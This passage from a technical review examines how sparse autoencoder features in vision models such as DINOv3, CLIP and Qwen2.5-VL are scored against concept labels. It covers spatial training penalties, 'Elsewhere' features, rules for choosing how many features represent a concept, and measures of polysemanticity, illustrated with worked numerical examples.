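The score $R = 1 - \mathcal{L}/\mathcal{L}_0$ compares the probe's loss $\mathcal{L}$ with $\mathcal{L}_0$, the loss of a probe that has only $b$ and so predicts the same probability for every patch. $R$ is 0 for a useless feature and 1 for a perfect one. Features score higher when their activation gives a reliable probability that the patch shows the concept.

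Purity@$k$ is the share of the $k$ patches that activate a feature most strongly that carry the same label. Coverage@$\tau$ is the share of classes whose best feature reaches an average precision of at least $\tau$. Because purity is measured per feature rather than per class, it can be high even when most classes have no matching feature.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 patches, of which 200 show a bed. A broad feature fires on 150 bed patches and 50 others, while a narrow one fires on 20 bed patches and no others. Each feature has the same activation wherever it fires.

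| Score for "bed" | Broad feature | Narrow feature |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Average precision | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Probe $R$ | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Purity@16 | about 0.75 | 1.00 |

Purity prefers the narrow feature, which misses nine tenths of the beds. The other scores all prefer the broad one.

### What autoencoders recover from ADE20K

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* applied most of these scores to ADE20K. The researchers resized each image to give 256 patches and took the patch vectors from the last layer of DINOv3 ViT-L/16. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on 100 million such vectors from ImageNet, without ADE20K labels. For each of 151 classes, they fitted a separate logistic probe on each feature, about 2.5 million probes in total, and kept the feature with the lowest loss. They chose among the autoencoders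 using ADE20K's training images and reported scores on its validation images, so this choice could not inflate the scores.

The autoencoders were compared with k-means clustering into 16,384 clusters, principal component analysis (PCA), and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF), which adds up learned parts with weights that cannot be negative.

| Method | Active per patch | Probe $R$ | mAP | Purity@16 | Coverage@0.3 |
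|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 256 | 0.259 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| ReLU autoencoder | 379 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka with TopK | 64 | 0.479 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.576 |

K-means has the highest purity in this table, but its coverage of 0.026 amounts to only about 4 of the 151 classes, and its best cluster for "person" fired on roads. The likely explanation is the same as in the bed example. With more than 100 clusters per class, the patches nearest a cluster's centre are probably near-duplicates, so they share a label, but the cluster contains only a small part of its class.

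Reconstruction error is also a misleading guide to how well features match the classes. A Matryoshka autoencoder without TopK used only 6.5 features per patch and had about twice the error of PCA, but its coverage was 0.405, compared with 0.079 for PCA. Larger versions of DINOv3 were also harder to reconstruct, but their features matched the classes better.

Even with the best autoencoder, about 64 classes had no feature that reached an average precision of 0.3. The scores don't show whether the autoencoder divided those classes among several features or whether DINOv3 represents them poorly. The study's comparison of backbones is ambiguous in the same way. With the Perception Encoder, a network trained to match images with text, mAP was only 0.110. The researchers suggest that training without captions produces vectors better suited to sparse decomposition. But the Perception Encoder's patch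 vectors may contain less information about ADE20K's classes, and the study reports no probe on the full vectors that would rule this out.

The researchers repeated the experiment on fish. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with TopK on 56,300 images and tested it on 4,600 others from FishVista, a collection with masks for ten body parts. The mAP was 0.543, and 7 of the 10 parts had a feature with an average precision of at least 0.3. Parts that occupy few patches had much lower average precision than common ones. The researchers conclude that applications to rare structures may need more data, targeted sampling, or new ways of learning dictionaries.

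Some of this trend comes from the score, however, because an unrelated feature would get an average precision of about 0.3 for a part that fills 30% of the patches but only 0.003 for one that fills 0.3%. Subtracting this chance level, or reporting probe $R$ for each part, would show how much of the difference comes from the features.

### Why activation maps have holes

The usual training loss adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty for each patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches and their codes in the same way therefore leaves the total unchanged. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) trace a common fault of activation maps to this property. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under the assumption that each patch has its concepts independently of its neighbours. Photographs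 violate this assumption, since a patch next to grass usually shows grass too. DINOv2's activations also violate it, because a patch's true neighbours predict its vector better than an equal number of random patches from the same image.

If two neighbouring patches of lawn differ slightly in shade, the loss may be a little lower when a different feature reconstructs each, and no term in the loss penalises the switch. Across the whole lawn, each feature's map then has holes where the other fires. This fragmentation lowers each feature's recall, and therefore its IoU and F1, even when both features fire only on grass. It resembles feature splitting, except that the boundary between the two features can run through a single object in a single image.

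To measure this, Mencattini and colleagues compared how quickly codes and masks vary across the patch grid. The finest scale's share of the variation was more than four times as large in the codes of standard autoencoders as in the masks. The pattern held for ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders. This comparison probably overstates the fragmentation, because a mask is uniform inside each region, and a feature that correctly follows shading or texture would also add fine variation.

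### Training on neighbouring patches together

Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part $s_i$, for content that neighbours share, and a local part $r_i$, for edges and small objects. If $x_i$ is the patch's vector and $\hat{x}_i$ the reconstruction from both parts, the loss for an image is

$$\sum_i \Big(\tfrac12\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2+\lambda_S\lVert s_i\rVert_1+\lambda_R\lVert r_i\rVert_1\Big)+\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2+\kappa\sum_i\lVert r_i\rVert^2-\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2\Big],$$

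where $(i,j)$ runs over pairs of neighbouring patches. The first term in the square brackets makes it costly for the smooth codes of neighbours to differ. The last term rewards differences between local codes, and the constant $\kappa$ keeps that reward from growing without limit. The TopK versions drop the two $\lambda$ penalties.

In the final design, the encoder computes $s_i$ from the 12 nearest patches, excluding patch $i$ itself. A smooth feature can fire on a patch because of what surrounds it, so its firing there is weaker evidence of what that patch contains. A simpler version that computes $s_i$ from the patch alone scored about 2 points lower in F1 at the median, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on using the neighbouring patches.

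**Concept F1 and its normalisation.** For each class, Mencattini and colleagues pool the patches of all images that contain the class, count a feature as firing when its activation is above zero, and take the highest F1 of any feature. They then divide it by the F1 of a linear probe trained with labels on the full DINOv2 vectors, and average this ratio over classes. The normalised score measures how much of the class information a linear probe can read from the full vectors is available from a single feature, which the Perception Encoder result left open.

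The normalisation leaves out every class on which the probe's own F1 is 0.6 or less, so it favours classes that are easy to decode. The pool also includes only images that contain the class, so false positives in other images don't count. A feature for furniture in general could therefore score well for "bed" even if it fires on sofas in photographs without a bed.

Masks cannot reveal the true features of a real network, so the researchers also generated synthetic activations from 256 known directions on a 16 × 16 grid, mixing broad regions with small local spots. They used F1 to measure how well the learned features matched the true firing patterns in 300 pairs of runs for each type of autoencoder. Spatial-SAE had the higher F1 in every pair for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and in 85% of pairs for ReLU. Its reconstruction was always better with JumpReLU and always worse with the other three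 types.

These win rates overstate the benefit of the spatial penalty, because Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of the data separately, while the standard autoencoder received only their sum. In a related set of 159 configurations with TopK, separating the input without adding the penalty beat the standard autoencoder on F1 in 98% of cases. A fairer test adds the penalty to a model that already receives the separated input. In that test, the penalty improved F1 in 91% of configurations at its lowest strength and 79% at its highest.

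On real DINOv2 activations, the encoder has to estimate both parts itself, so the comparison is cleaner. For autoencoders with 3,072 features trained on ADE20K images, with 16 active features per patch, normalised F1 rose by 4 to 8 points across all four types. TopK gained the most, but its $R^2$, the percentage of variance that the autoencoder reproduces, fell from 70.4 to 52.4.

| Active features per patch (TopK) | Standard $R^2$ | Standard F1 | Spatial $R^2$ | Spatial F1 |
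|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 67.0 |
| 16 | 70.4 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 65.4 |
| 64 | 83.3 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 91.2 | 48.0 | 69.1 | 57.3 |

The spatial autoencoder's advantage nearly disappears when it is compared with a standard one of equal reconstruction instead of equal sparsity. At an $R^2$ of 61.1, the standard autoencoder scores 58.0 and the spatial one 61.0, a gap little larger than the spread between training runs. At an $R^2$ of about 70, their scores are level. Among ReLU autoencoders with an $R^2$ of 66.1, the standard one scores higher, 49.1 to 44.8. Mencattini and colleagues regard reconstruction as secondary, because a dictionary can reconstruct better by mixing concepts in its features, and they describe their method as trading some reconstruction for features that match concepts better. That trade is useful for someone who wants whole regions from a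 few features per patch. The results don't show that the spatial penalty finds concepts that a sparser standard autoencoder would miss.

Reconstruction error is greatest for fine spatial detail. The researchers think this is where the error should fall because, in their view, concepts appear as broad patterns. That holds for grass and ceilings, but small objects consist of fine detail, and an average over easily decoded classes could hide damage to them.

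They also score region coherence, which measures how much more alike the codes of two patches are when the patches lie in the same region than when they lie the same distance apart in different regions. With TopK it rose from 15.5 to 25.9. But coherence can rise while features stop matching concepts. In a test of penalty strengths, raising the penalty tenfold to its highest value increased coherence by a median of 16 points and lowered normalised F1 by 43. Smooth maps are easy to produce, so coherence is informative only alongside a score that uses the concept's identity.

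The chosen settings, applied unchanged to another collection, COCO-Stuff, improved normalised F1 by 1.4 to 7.1 points. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also rated the maps without being told which autoencoder had produced them. On average, its ratings favoured the spatial version for every type on both collections. On COCO-Stuff, its ratings of map quality rose by 0.34 to 0.74 points on a ten-point scale.

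### Regions from attention, and smoother inputs

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* uses whole regions instead of links between neighbours. The method clusters each image's patches by how strongly they attend to each other and how close together they are. It also adds two penalties, which are easiest to understand for features that are either on or off.

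- Exclusive sparsity penalises a feature for firing in several regions. It squares the feature's total over regions, so one feature active on a single patch in each of two regions costs $2^2 = 4$, while two features active in one region each cost $1 + 1 = 2$.
- Group sparsity penalises a region for using many features. It takes the square root of the number of patches on which each feature fires, so one feature on four patches of a region costs $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four features on one patch each cost 4.

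These autoencoders were trained on layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that accepts images. At layer 15, the average IoU between a feature's map and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, while the autoencoder still explained more than 99% of the variance. In a separate comparison, exclusive sparsity raised IoU from 0.524 to 0.568 but reduced the overlap in active features between patches in the same region from 0.199 to 0.080. Adding group sparsity raised the overlap back to 0.153 and lowered IoU slightly, to 0.555.

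These IoU figures are much weaker evidence than scores against human masks, because the reference regions come from the same clustering that defines the training penalties. The autoencoder was therefore scored on the kind of region it had learned to match. Each feature can also match a different kind of region in each image.

The penalties had mixed effects on how closely a feature's strongest examples resemble each other, as measured with a separate image encoder. At layer 15, this similarity rose from 0.492 to 0.518 for features that respond to both images and text, but fell from 0.479 to 0.441 for features that respond only to images. The image-only features' share of the dictionary also more than doubled, and the average weighted by each group's share fell from 0.488 to 0.473. At layer 5, similarity improved for both groups. The penalties make maps more region-shaped, but whether they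 make features more consistent in meaning depends on the layer.

Another option is to smooth the vectors before training the autoencoder. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) average CLIP's patch vectors over patches that DINO, a forerunner of DINOv2, treats as similar, then train a Matryoshka autoencoder with 8,192 features on the averages. They score locality as the highest IoU between a feature's map and any annotated part, and report 44.3 on PartImageNet, which labels animal and object parts, and 44.5 on COCO-Stuff. Both scores are higher than those of PatchSAE, the CLIP autoencoder of Lim and colleagues. CFM also scores higher on consistency, which measures whether the same part goes with the same feature across images.

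This comparison uses human labels, so it avoids the circularity of the attention clusters. However, it doesn't isolate the autoencoder's effect, because CFM also starts from smoother vectors than PatchSAE. The paper's segmentation results suggest that smoothing matters a great deal. Assigning regions to the closest class name gave an average IoU of 41.4 with smoothed CLIP vectors and no autoencoder, 41.3 with CFM, and 27.1 with an older CLIP method without smoothing. CFM's features also describe the smoothed vectors, so even if they match the labelled regions well, that doesn't show that CLIP's own patch vectors separate concepts as cleanly.

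Wittenmayer and colleagues had five people rate the consistency of each of about 1,000 features, using the images that activated it most strongly and the regions highlighted in them. The raters judged more than half of the features "mostly" or "completely" consistent.

### Features that fire away from their object

All of these scores and training methods assume that a feature for an object should fire on the object. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found exceptions in DINOv2. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features and expressed linear classifiers in terms of those features to see which contribute most to each prediction. For many ImageNet classes, the most important features included what they call an "Elsewhere" concept, which fires on patches all around the object but not on the object.

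Such a feature looks like a background detector, but it stopped firing when the researchers removed the object from the image. They suggest that it encodes something like "the object is present, but not on this patch". They say evidence for the object could also be spread over patches outside the object.

An Elsewhere feature for rabbits could fire on 196 of the 256 patches in every rabbit photograph, but not on the 60 that show the rabbit, and on no patches in other photographs. Its IoU and patch-level F1 for "rabbit" would be 0, but its selectivity over whole images, the score used for the butterflies, would be 1. Giving the feature a negative weight in the logistic probe hardly helps, because the feature is inactive both on rabbits and on every patch of the other photographs.

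High selectivity with no overlap is therefore a useful warning sign, though a feature for the object's usual background could produce the same result. The only way to tell the two apart is to change the image. If the rabbit is removed, a feature for grass keeps firing. For the same reason, Fel and colleagues warn that maps assigning a concept to the patches where it fires can mislead, and they recommend combining these maps with causal tests.

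A feature that does not overlap the mask may still carry the information that a classifier uses, so a low mask score cannot rule it out as a feature for the concept. But an Elsewhere feature is the wrong choice for marking the object in an image, and the mask scores correctly reject it. How much this matters in practice depends on how common Elsewhere features are. Fel and colleagues report them for many classes but do not say what share of the dictionary they make up.

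Outline features are also difficult to score. Fel and colleagues found that the 50 most important features for segmenting ADE20K scenes all followed the edges of objects. If an object covers a square of 10 × 10 patches, a perfect outline feature fires on the 36 patches along its edge and gets an IoU of 0.36, even though it may be exactly the feature that segmentation requires. Leaving out mixed patches may remove most of those 36, so that few remain for scoring the feature. A smoothness penalty also discourages such features unless a separate part of the code can hold them, as in Spatial-SAE.

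## Choosing how many top-ranked features stand for a concept

A score ranks every feature in the dictionary for a concept, but someone still has to choose $k$, the number of top-ranked features that stand for the concept.

The top features for a concept are easy to confuse with the top images for a feature, which are the images that activate it most strongly. *SAUCE* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for making a model ignore a chosen concept when it describes images. The paper prints the four top images for each of three features, and these show trains, violins and toilets respectively. The images indicate what each feature responds to most strongly, but they don't show whether the train feature fires on most trains or is the only feature for trains.

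To find the top images for a set of features, Klotz and colleagues rank images by the largest activation of any feature in the set. Activations of different features are not on a common scale, so one feature with large values can determine all four top images, which then give no information about the other features.

### Too few features and too many

If $k$ is too small, the selected features miss part of the concept. For example, if the autoencoder has split "dog" by breed, the top-ranked feature may activate only on retrievers.

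A $k$ that is too large adds false alarms. Suppose the concept counts as present whenever any of its $k$ features fires, and each feature fires on 5% of the images without the concept, independently of the others. A set of one feature then fires wrongly on 5% of those images, a set of three on 14%, and a set of ten on 40%. If one image in ten shows the concept, the set of ten has an F1 of at most 0.36, even if it never misses the concept.

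The right number differs between concepts. For "giraffe" in COCO, Klotz and colleagues found that one feature was enough for all four retrieved pictures to show giraffes, with dictionaries of both 256 and 2,048 features. For birds with purple underparts in CUB, they allowed up to three features, but none of the top four images showed the attribute. They suggest that the autoencoder saw too few examples to learn a feature for it, since very few birds in the collection have purple underparts. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, a rule that always keeps the top $k$ will still return $k$ unsuitable features.

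### Fixed numbers and thresholds

The simplest rule keeps the same number of features for every concept. Li and colleagues do this in the vision encoders of two vision-language models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. They trained a ReLU autoencoder on the second-to-last layer of each encoder, with 64 times as many features as the encoder's width (65,536 for LLaVA and 81,920 for Llama). They used only the last image token, which they expect to describe the whole image. In LLaVA's encoder, a version of CLIP, the CLS token comes first, so the last token would belong to a corner patch. It can describe the whole image only to the extent that attention has moved information there.

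The method selects features by comparing images that contain the concept with images that don't, using 200 training images per concept. It scores every feature with Cywiński and Deja's normalised contrast and keeps the top $k$. As the model runs, the method multiplies the activations of those features by −0.5 and passes the decoded result to the next layer.

The 60 concepts range from objects and sports to colours, materials and emotions, and a $k$ that suits "tiger" may not suit "relaxed". With LLaVA, the target concept disappeared from 86.3% of the descriptions for objects and sports and 83.1% for the more abstract concepts. Other concepts of the same type were preserved 90.6% of the time for objects and sports, but 82.7% for the abstract group. Li and colleagues suggest that concrete concepts have more independent and localised features. An unsuitable $k$ for the abstract concepts could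 also explain the gap, but the paper reports neither its $k$ nor results for other values.

A fixed score threshold keeps more features for a concept that has many high-scoring ones. Cywiński and Deja's released code instead uses percentiles of the scores, which keep the same share of the dictionary for every concept. This is equivalent to using the same $k$ for every concept and setting it in proportion to dictionary size. The 99.99th percentile keeps about five features out of 49,152. When *ESSI* applied the code's three percentiles to a dictionary of 5,120 features for a diffusion model, each kept only the top feature.

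A fixed score cut-off is not equally strict across autoencoders and concepts. A difference of means of 2 may be large for one autoencoder and small for another, and the same F1 cut-off is stricter for rare concepts than for common ones.

### Removing features that fire almost everywhere

Some features fire on nearly every input and still reach the top of a ranking. If such a feature supplies 5.5% of all activation on images with the concept and 5.0% on other images, its normalised contrast is 0.005. A feature that fires only on the concept and supplies 0.4% of the activation there scores 0.004, so it ranks lower.

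In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) train one autoencoder for four blocks of the diffusion model SDXL 1.0 and all 50 steps of its generation process. They measure how often each feature fires on 3,000 prompts set aside for this, discard every feature with a frequency above 0.9, and then keep the ten features with the highest normalised contrast in each block.

The frequency filter can also remove features that matter. The "cyberpunk" style consists of neon colours, reflections and strong lighting across the whole scene, and Lei and Yao found that the filter readily removes the widely spread features that respond to it. A feature that fires on more than 90% of ordinary material can't be specific to cyberpunk, so the style may depend partly on how strongly general features fire, which the filter doesn't measure. Raising $k$ from 10 to 50 generally weakened the five styles Lei and Yao tested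 but did not fully remove them.

The test result also depends on which image collection is used to measure frequency. Every photograph in CUB shows a bird, so a perfect bird feature would fire on all of them and fail the test, but it would pass on a broad collection such as ImageNet.

Lei and Yao also checked whether the top ten features stay the same when the data change. They measured the overlap between two top-ten sets as intersection over union. When they ranked the features separately on two random halves of the prompts, the average overlap was 0.811, or about nine shared features out of ten. When they kept the prompts and changed the random seed used for generation, it was 0.525, or about seven out of ten. They think random variation accumulates over the 50 steps, so they average over several seeds. A vision transformer that encodes photographs has no such seed, so the split by prompts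 better indicates how the top ten would change with a different sample of labelled images.

### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

All the rules so far evaluate each feature separately. If the two best features fire on the same images, the second adds nothing, while a lower-ranked feature might cover images that both miss. Klotz and colleagues therefore build the set one feature at a time, using an algorithm they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. It adapts matching pursuit, an established method for rebuilding a signal from a few components, to binary data.

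The algorithm takes as input the labels $y$, which are 1 for every image that shows the concept, and the binarised activations $z^l$ of each feature $l$. It tracks a residual, which marks the concept images that no chosen feature has covered yet. At the start, the residual equals $y$ and the set of chosen features is empty. Each round has four steps.

1. Find the feature whose firing pattern best matches the residual.
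2. Combine it with the features already in the set by a logical OR, so that the set fires on an image if any of its features does.
3. Compare the combined pattern with the original labels $y$. If F1 has not risen, discard the new feature and stop.
4. Otherwise keep the feature, and remove from the residual every image on which it fires.

The algorithm also stops when the set has $k$ features, so $k$ is an upper limit here. A concept with one good feature can end up with a set of one.

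An invented example shows the difference from a plain ranking. Of 100 images, 10 show the concept. Feature A fires on nine of those 10 and on nine images without the concept. Feature B fires on five concept images, all among A's nine, and on no other images. Feature C fires on the other five concept images and on one image without the concept.

| Feature | F1 against the labels | F1 against the residual after choosing B |
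|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.91 |

The top two features by score are B and A. Since A fires on everything that B does, the pair fires on the same images as A alone and has an F1 of 0.64, which is lower than B's own score. The greedy algorithm also starts with B, but the residual then contains only the five concept images that B missed. C covers all five with one false alarm, so the algorithm picks C. Together, B and C cover all ten concept images with one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.95. The algorithm then stops because the residual is empty and no other feature can raise F1.

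To score a whole autoencoder, Klotz and colleagues average the F1 of the final sets. With $A$ attributes and $S_a$ the set chosen for attribute $a$, the matching score is

$$\text{MATCHScore} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} F_1\Big(y_a,\ \bigvee_{l \in S_a} z^l\Big),$$

where $\bigvee$ is the logical OR. The formula in the paper has a logical AND, $\bigwedge$, in this place. That must be a misprint. The algorithm combines features with OR, and so does the paper's test on edited images, which takes the maximum over the set. With AND, B and C would never fire together and their set would score 0 instead of 0.95.

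However, OR does not suit the "striped belly" example that Klotz and colleagues use to motivate their method, where the concept is split between two features and both must fire. Suppose 10 of 100 birds have a striped belly. The stripe feature fires on 20 birds and the belly feature on 50, and the only birds on which both fire are the 10 with striped bellies. AND would identify the attribute perfectly, whereas OR would fire on 60 birds and have an F1 of 0.29. The algorithm would keep only the stripe feature, with an F1 of 0.67, because that feature already fires on every bird with a striped belly.

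The greedy search can also miss the best set. It makes about 12,000 comparisons for each attribute when choosing three features from a dictionary of 4,096, while checking every set of three would take about 11 billion. One cause of the misses is step 1, which counts a feature's firings on concept images already covered as false alarms, although they don't harm the combined pattern. Suppose that after choosing B, the candidates are D, which fires on two of B's five images and two of the remaining five, and E, which fires on two of the remaining five and on one image without the concept. E matches the residual better, with an F1 of 0.50 against 0.44, so the algorithm picks it and the combined pattern reaches 0.78. Adding D would have given 0.82. Choosing the feature that most increases the F1 of the combined pattern would avoid this particular mistake.

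### Why precision counts for more when features combine

In step 1, Klotz and colleagues recommend replacing F1 with $F_{0.5}$, a member of the family

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2 FN + FP}.$$

A miss counts as much as a false alarm when $\beta = 1$, and a quarter as much when $\beta = 0.5$. When features are combined with OR, adding a feature can fix a miss but not a false alarm, so it makes sense to choose precise features first.

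Suppose that, in the invented example, A fires on seven of the images without the concept instead of nine, and C's false alarm is on a different image from any of A's. A's F1 rises to 0.69, above B's 0.67, so the F1 search now starts with A. It then adds C to cover the one remaining concept image, giving a set with eight false alarms and an F1 of 0.71. Under $F_{0.5}$, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.83, so the search starts with B, adds C and reaches 0.95 as before.

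Klotz and colleagues averaged scores over the 312 attributes of CUB. With $\beta = 1$, the first feature gave quite a high score, but adding more features soon stopped raising it. Lower values of $\beta$ needed larger sets of features and tended to reach higher final scores. Klotz and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.5$ as a compromise between a high final score and a small set.

### Greedy sets on birds and everyday scenes

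Klotz and colleagues tested the method on the final-layer CLS tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU autoencoders on images from CUB and COCO. For all four types on both datasets, greedily chosen sets of up to three features matched the labels better than the best single feature. $F_{0.5}$ tended to give the highest scores of the three $\beta$ values they tried. On CUB, the advantage was larger with DINOv2 than with CLIP, because single DINOv2 features scored poorly at every dictionary size.

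With $\beta = 1$, part of this result is guaranteed, because selection starts with the best single feature and never adds one that lowers F1 on the same images. The comparison is still informative because the reported scores subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder under the same matching rule. The untrained autoencoder also scores higher with up to three features than with one, but the trained ones gained more.

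Klotz and colleagues also compared the greedy sets with the plain top $k$ by F1. For Matryoshka autoencoders on COCO, the plain top ten had an adjusted score of 0.08 with 256 features and 0.16 with 2,048. The greedy method with a limit of ten scored 0.34 and 0.40. They conclude that choosing features by the residual is essential for larger sets. But the greedy method can also stop early and the plain ranking can't, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using the residual. A plain ranking that stopped when F1 no longer rose would also have avoided the collapse.

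Klotz and colleagues settled on $k = 3$ because scores levelled off beyond that point, but this limit leaves out features for many attributes. When they raised it to 20 for a TopK autoencoder on CUB, half of the attributes used more than five features. Very few used more than ten, and the researchers infer that the autoencoder has not properly learned an attribute that needs so many. Three is therefore a reasonable default for comparing autoencoders, where the average matters. To find all the features for one particular attribute, it is better to let the set grow until its score levels off.

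Another experiment replaced the binary search with a greedy method that uses the size of the activations. With sets of three features on COCO, the greedy method was competitive at small and moderate dictionary sizes but fell behind at the largest. On CUB, its scores were close to zero. The matching score uses only binarised activations, which favours methods that also select features from binarised activations, so the result doesn't show that activation size is useless for finding a concept's features.

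### The smallest set on which a probe still works

Another way to choose $k$ is to test how many top-ranked features a probe needs to recognise the concept. *ESSI* does this for 20 objects in the diffusion model SDXL-Turbo. A segmentation model masks the object in each generated image. *ESSI* then ranks the features by normalised contrast, averaging only over patches inside the masks so that the background doesn't affect the ranking.

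The method chooses $k$ by training logistic regression probes to tell patches inside the object from patches outside it in the same images. One probe uses every feature in the dictionary, and the others use only the top $k$, for different values of $k$. The method picks the smallest $k$, up to 64, at which the top-$k$ probe reaches 95% of the full probe's accuracy on images held out from training. A binary search finds this value by training only a few probes, on the assumption that accuracy never falls as $k$ grows.

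Accuracy is a weak criterion for small objects. If an object covers 5% of the patches and the full probe is 98% accurate, the target of 95% of the full probe's accuracy is about 93%. A probe that labels every patch "not the object" is 95% accurate, so a single useless feature would pass. Requiring 95% of the full probe's F1 instead would prevent this.

The smallest set of features that can detect a concept may be too small to remove it. If a dictionary has separate features for the ears, face and paws of rabbits, the ear feature might be enough for a probe to recognise rabbits. Blocking only that feature would leave the face and paw features active.

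*ESSI* compared its probe rule with Cywiński and Deja's search, which generates images for every combination of eight values of $k$ and seven removal strengths, then keeps the best combination. The removal score averages the share of target images that a classifier no longer recognises and the share of images of other objects that it still identifies correctly. A removal that changes nothing scores about 0.5. When both methods tuned the strength on generated images, the full search scored 0.960 and the probe rule 0.911. When a probe set the strength as well, the scores were 0.850 and 0.833.

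The probe rule chooses its features with about 9,000 times less computation than the full search and scores 0.833. With the strength tuned on generated images, it scores 0.911, but tuning takes far more computation than choosing the features, so the whole procedure needs only about eight times less computation than the full search.

Results differ widely between objects. With tuned strengths, the probe rule scored 0.51 for "human" and 0.56 for "flowers", so it hardly removed them, while the full search scored 0.87 and 0.97. The probe rule may have scored lower because it selected too few features, but the two methods also rank features differently, since only the probe rule uses masks.

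The same study tested two methods that choose features jointly instead of taking the top-ranked ones. One starts with 64 candidates and repeatedly drops the features with the smallest weights in a probe. The other uses an optimiser to search for the best set of each size up to eight. When a probe determined the removal strength, both scored 0.830, almost the same as the simple ranking. With tuned strengths they scored 0.845 and 0.804, below the ranking's 0.911. These figures come from a single random seed, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

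## Features that respond to several concepts

One feature can be selected for several concepts, however many features a rule keeps per concept. Suppose a feature fires on 90 of 100 photographs labelled "dog" and on 60 of 100 labelled "cat". At least five kinds of feature could fire at these rates.

| What the feature responds to | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated things, such as floppy ears and tabby stripes | Its images fall into separate groups, and either thing is enough without the other |
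| A broader concept, such as furry animals | It also fires on rabbits and foxes, and on little else |
| Something that occurs with both, such as sofas | It fires on the sofa's patches and on empty sofas, but not on dogs outdoors |
| Dogs, with a weak response to cats | Its activation is about 8 on dogs and 1 on cats, so a threshold of 4 leaves only dogs |
| Nearly everything | It fires on most photographs in a broad collection, whatever their label |

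A feature's firing rate on a broad collection of images is the easiest thing to check, but it is not conclusive. Lim and colleagues note that a feature that fires very often may represent a common concept or may be uninterpretable noise.

Looking only at the images that activate a feature most strongly can miss some of the concepts it responds to. In the dog and cat example, the ten strongest images would all show dogs, and the cats would appear only further down the ranking. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) therefore inspect the ten strongest, ten middle and ten weakest images on which a feature fires. In their examples from an ordinary TopK autoencoder, the images become less coherent as the activation weakens.

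Things that occur together are easier to separate on patches than on whole images. Wittenmayer and colleagues note that "field" and "cow" often share a photograph but rarely a patch. Patches cannot distinguish a feature for a broader concept from one for an unrelated mixture, because both fire on the animals themselves. Telling them apart requires images of things missing from the original table, such as rabbits and foxes.

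It is hardest to show that a feature's concepts are unrelated, because the evidence is partly a failure to find a link between them, as with the DINOv2 feature that responds to Brazilian scenes and lamps. More than one of these descriptions can also apply to the same feature, such as one that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to an unrelated object.

### Label entropy and purity

Label entropy measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over labels. Lim and colleagues add up the feature's activations on the images of each class $c$ to get $s_c$, and compute

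$$p_c = \frac{s_c}{\sum_{c'} s_{c'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c .$$

The logarithm to base 2 gives the answer in bits. An entropy of 0 means that all the activation comes from one class.

A "dog" feature that spreads its activation evenly over 100 breed classes has $p_c = 0.01$ for each of them, so its entropy is $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits, even though it has only one meaning. A feature split evenly between violins and toilets has an entropy of only 1 bit, so it would appear much cleaner in a ranking by entropy. Replacing the 100 breed labels with the single label "dog" would reduce the first feature's entropy to 0 without changing the feature.

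The number of images also limits how high a feature's entropy can be. Lim and colleagues compute entropy from a feature's reference images, which are the images with the highest mean activation. With 16 reference images, the entropy cannot exceed 4 bits, so a feature for all dogs and a feature for ten breeds would look more alike than they are. In their autoencoder, many high-entropy features that fired rarely and weakly were uninterpretable. Other high-entropy features were interpretable and represented a style shared by images of many classes.

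To separate these, they add the standard deviation of the labels, using the fact that ImageNet's labels follow the WordNet hierarchy. Dog breeds are close together in the class list, while blue things are scattered through it. The standard deviation is about 29 for 100 consecutive class numbers and about 289 for 100 numbers spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, although the entropy is 6.64 bits in both cases. But putting the classes in a single order can place unrelated ones next to each other, and a feature that responds to two such classes would also have a low standard deviation.

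Purity measures how far one class dominates the images on which a feature fires. Jacquier and colleagues find the most frequent class among all these images. Binary purity is that class's share of the images, and weighted purity is its share of the summed activation.

If a feature fires at 8 on 50 dog images and at 1 on 40 cat images, its binary purity is $50/90 = 0.56$ and its weighted purity is $400/440 = 0.91$. A large gap like this indicates that activation strength separates the concepts. Weighted purity can mislead, however, because the dominant class is chosen by image count alone. With 40 dogs at 8 and 50 cats at 1, the dominant class is "cat" and the weighted purity is $50/370 = 0.14$, although the feature detects dogs as well as before.

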